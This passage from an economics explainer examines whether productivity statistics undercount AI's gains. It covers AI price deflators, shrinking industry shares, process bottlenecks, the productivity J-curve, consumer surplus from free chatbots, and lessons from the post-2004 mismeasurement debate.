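Deflators work best for products that stay the same, but software changes often. An analysis from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, considers a company that adds AI to an existing program without changing the price. The deflator should fall because customers are getting a better program, but software deflators are often too coarse or slow to reflect the improvement. Software prices have risen recently, and Carollo and colleagues suggest that added AI features may be part of the reason. If a company charges 10% more for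 a program that AI has made 20% more useful, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 8%. Statisticians who miss the improvement will record 10% inflation and understate output.

The prices of AI models have fallen so fast that estimates of real output depend heavily on the choice of deflator. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built a deflator from prices on OpenRouter. They sorted models into tiers by performance and tracked the lowest price in each tier each month. The price per token (a fragment of text) fell about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But the number of tokens models used to answer the same kind of question grew about 2.2-fold a year. After adjusting for this, a dollar bought about 16 times as much, equivalent to a 94% fall in price. Statistical agencies treat falls of 20 to 30% a year as exceptional.

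Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140%, from about $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. After they adjusted for quality, with a separate deflator for training new models, AI output grew by more than 2,000%. If all of this improvement had reached final products, it would have added two percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and four in 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey call these figures an upper bound, and the true effect is probably far smaller. Suppose an insurer pays $16 to have AI draft 1,000 letters, and a year later the same letters cost $1. The insurer saves $15. If it instead spends $16 again and gets 16,000 letters, the index shows 16 times as much output, even though the insurer had only 1,000 letters to send. The deflator uses benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that the link between those scores and economic usefulness is uncertain.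 They do not claim that errors in measuring AI are large enough today to change the headline figures much.

Official prices do seem to reflect some difference between industries that use a lot of AI and those that don't. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) used the industry accounts of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) to compare the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest. After allowing for earlier trends, they found that prices in the AI-intensive industries rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in 2022 and 2023.

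If AI caused the difference, the official deflators capture at least some of its effect on prices. But ChatGPT did not exist for most of 2022, and prices in the other industries may have risen faster for unrelated reasons, such as energy costs. Highfill and Samuels do not claim a causal effect. They say economists need data on what each industry spends on AI, and deflators that hold the quality of that AI constant.

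### Industries that shrink as they get cheaper

A stronger version of the abundance argument works even if every deflator is perfect. National productivity growth is roughly a weighted sum:

national growth ≈ sum over industries of (share of spending × productivity growth)

Suppose illustrations make up 10% of all spending and productivity in the industry grows 20% a year, compared with 1% everywhere else. National productivity growth is then 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1%, or 2.9%. After a few years, the price of illustrations has halved, but customers buy only a fifth more of them. They now spend $60 for every $100 they spent before, so if total spending is the same, the industry's share is 6%. National growth drops to 0.06 × 20% + 0.94 × 1%, or about 2.1%, although productivity growth has not slowed in any industry.

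The industry's share shrinks only if sales grow too little to offset the fall in price. If the price halves, sales must less than double. In the first example customers bought twice as many, so the studio's revenue stayed at $1,000. If they had bought three times as many, revenue would have risen to $1,500, and the industry would have counted for more in national growth from then on. Insurance meets the condition in Musalem's argument, because cheaper claims handling doesn't lead to more accidents. AI itself has not met it so far, because spending on it has more than doubled each year while prices collapsed.

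The smaller contribution shown in the statistics is also accurate. When customers spent $100 on illustrations, halving the price would have saved them $50 on the same purchases. Now that they spend $60, halving it again would save them only $30. Further progress in the industry is therefore worth less to them, though the gains from earlier years remain in the level of national productivity.

Changes in industry shares have made little difference in the past. Byrne and colleagues recalculated US TFP growth as if every industry had kept its 1987 share of the economy. By 2013, services and other industries whose output is hard to measure had gained about 10 percentage points of share. Their TFP had barely grown, while TFP in the other industries had grown about 2% a year. These figures roughly imply that the shift was cutting national growth by 0.2 points a year by 2013. The actual effect was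 smaller, partly because the fastest-growing industries within each group had gained share. AI could change prices much faster, but it would have to transform a large part of the economy before shrinking shares noticeably held back national growth.

### Bottlenecks inside a process

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single job. If 4 hours of a 10-hour process become ten times faster, those hours shrink to 0.4, and the whole process takes 6.4 hours. In general, if a fraction *p* of the time becomes *k* times faster:

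gain = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

With *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 10, the gain is only 1.56 times. The meeting in Ozkan's example, which two people still have to attend, is part of the 6 hours that have not changed.

Scientific research may run into the same limit. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. AI agents may soon propose far more hypotheses than before, but someone still has to find out which are true.

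A bottleneck reduces the real gain without causing the statistics to miss it. If a laboratory has twice as many hypotheses but tests the same number as before, it has no additional drugs or materials for statisticians to overlook. If a company uses the faster process to finish 56% more jobs in the same hours, the extra jobs are counted like any others. If bottlenecks explain the weak national figures, those figures would be accurate, and the remedy would be more laboratories or fewer meetings rather than better statistics.

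### When firms build something that does not count as output

Statisticians can miss a gain more easily when a company spends staff time preparing to use AI. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) studied how technologies such as AI require complementary investments that are often intangible. The national accounts count a server as an investment, and therefore as part of GDP, but they mostly treat the cost of retraining staff and redesigning procedures as an ordinary expense, even though that work will also help the company later.

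Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each settle one claim a day. In the first year of an AI project, ten of them stop settling claims and spend their time designing a new process. In the second year they return to claims, and the new process lets the insurer settle 121 a day. For simplicity, the process is worth what it cost, which is the work of ten people for a year, and it becomes outdated after one year of use. Leaving out offices and computers:

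true productivity = (measured output + new intangible capital) / (measured inputs + intangible capital used up)

| | Claims a day | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 100 | 100 / 100 = 1.00 | 100 / 100 = 1.00 |
| Year 1, building the process | 90 | 90 / 100 = 0.90 | (90 + 10) / 100 = 1.00 |
| Year 2, using the process | 121 | 121 / 100 = 1.21 | 121 / (100 + 10) = 1.10 |

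Measured productivity falls 10% in the first year, although the insurer is no less efficient. In the second year the true gain is 10%, but measured productivity is 21% above its starting level because the statistics omit the process as an input, just as they earlier omitted it as an output. If AI follows this J-curve, the productivity figures are too low now and will later overstate its benefits.

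The effect could be large enough to matter for the weak figures of 2026. Suppose the average full-time employee spent 12 minutes a week more than in the previous year, or 0.5% of a 40-hour week, on learning to use AI or reorganizing work around it. If that time was as valuable as the rest of the week, measured productivity growth would be about half a percentage point too low. Correcting for this would roughly cancel the 0.42% fall in adjusted TFP over the year to mid-2026. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much time people spend this way. The extra time would also have to rise to 24 minutes in the next year and 36 in the year after to keep lowering measured growth by as much.

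Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the size of the error for earlier technology. After adjusting for intangible investment connected to computer hardware and software, they found that the level of US TFP was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017. That gap had built up over many years, so the error in a typical year's growth was much smaller. AI companies' own research is less of a problem, because the national accounts have treated research and development as investment since a revision of the international standards in 2008. Most of the uncounted investment is made by their customers, such as the insurer.

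### Free chatbots and GDP

GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from services they don't pay for. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays for it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, US consumers' surplus from generative AI was running at an annual rate of $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

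*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much people value the AI tools they use. In March 2026, the researchers asked about 2,000 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. They used the answers to estimate a curve showing the share of people who would keep access at each price. The area under the curve gives an average value of $124.50 a month per user, or about $172 billion a year for 115 million users.

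The average depends heavily on a minority of users. Roughly 12% refused to give up AI even for $500. The calculation caps their value at that amount, but they account for around $60 of the $124.50 average. Half of the users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be only about $16 billion. The question was also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they actually have to give up AI.

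A large consumer surplus does not by itself mean the productivity figures are wrong. Byrne and colleagues argue that people who use free digital services mostly combine them with their own spare time, as they do when they watch television or play soccer with their children. A free chatbot that plans a claims handler's vacation makes the handler better off, but it doesn't help the insurer settle claims. Nearly half the people in the Stanford survey also used AI for work, so some of the value they put on it may come from finishing their work sooner. Part of that gain could already be in their employers' output.

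BEA researchers have tried to include free services in GDP while staying closer to its usual rules. In *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) treat free content as part of a barter in which users give something in return, such as their attention to advertising. Counting this content raises GDP growth by 0.22 percentage points a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 0.09 points from 1995 to 2022. The difference of about 0.13 points a year covers all free content, not just AI.

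Free AI can also make measured productivity too high. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* notes that the productivity accounts do not consistently record free services as inputs. If the insurer's staff settle more claims with a free chatbot, the extra claims count as output, but the chatbot doesn't count as an input. Measured TFP then rises by more than it should.

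### The search for missing growth after 2004

Economists had a similar debate about smartphones and the internet. US labor productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2015, while people gained free search engines, social networks and online maps. Some economists suspected that growth had continued but no longer showed up in the statistics. Chad Syverson, who later worked on the J-curve, tested the idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016).

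Syverson calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, the US economy would have produced at least $2.7 trillion more in 2015, or $8,400 per person. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, that much new value since 2004 would have to be missing from the statistics. GDP has never included consumer surplus, so the surplus that already existed in 2004 can't explain any of the gap. The largest published estimate of the surplus from internet-linked technologies was less than a third of the missing amount, even though it was based on a very generous value for people's time online.

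Productivity had also slowed in dozens of other countries, and Syverson found that the slowdown was no larger in those that produced or used more digital technology. Hidden output could also push measured national income above measured national output, if companies were paying workers to make things they then gave away. Income did exceed output after 2004, but the gap had opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it reflected high profits rather than wages.

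Byrne and colleagues reached the same conclusion from price data. They found substantial mismeasurement, but it had distorted growth more in 1995–2004, when the United States still made many more of its own computers and communications equipment. Correcting the figures for both periods made the slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger. Including a broader range of intangible investment did not explain the slowdown in TFP either.

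These results make it hard to argue that AI's gains are hidden. An error that was always there lowers measured growth in every period, so the error must have grown since 2022 to explain why AI's arrival has made so little difference. The BEA researchers' figures suggest that the error for free content has grown, but by only about 0.13 points a year. Consumer surplus from AI grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. Adding the two figures would count much of the same benefit twice.

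One of Syverson's tests is less convincing for AI than it was for the internet. If mismeasurement explained the whole slowdown after 2004, labor productivity in the digital industries would have to have risen 363% in 11 years, which Syverson considered hard to believe. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's quality-adjusted output grew more than 2,000% in a single year. An industry improving that fast could add a lot of unrecorded value while it is still small, as long as its customers can use the improvement.

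Korinek and McKelvey accept the conclusion about the earlier technologies, but think AI could turn out differently. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so their benefits were limited by people's time and attention. AI may eventually replace some of that human work and remove the limit. The real gains would then be much larger, and errors in the deflators would matter more. But statisticians could easily count many of those gains without a new way of valuing AI, such as when an insurer settles twice as many claims with the same staff.
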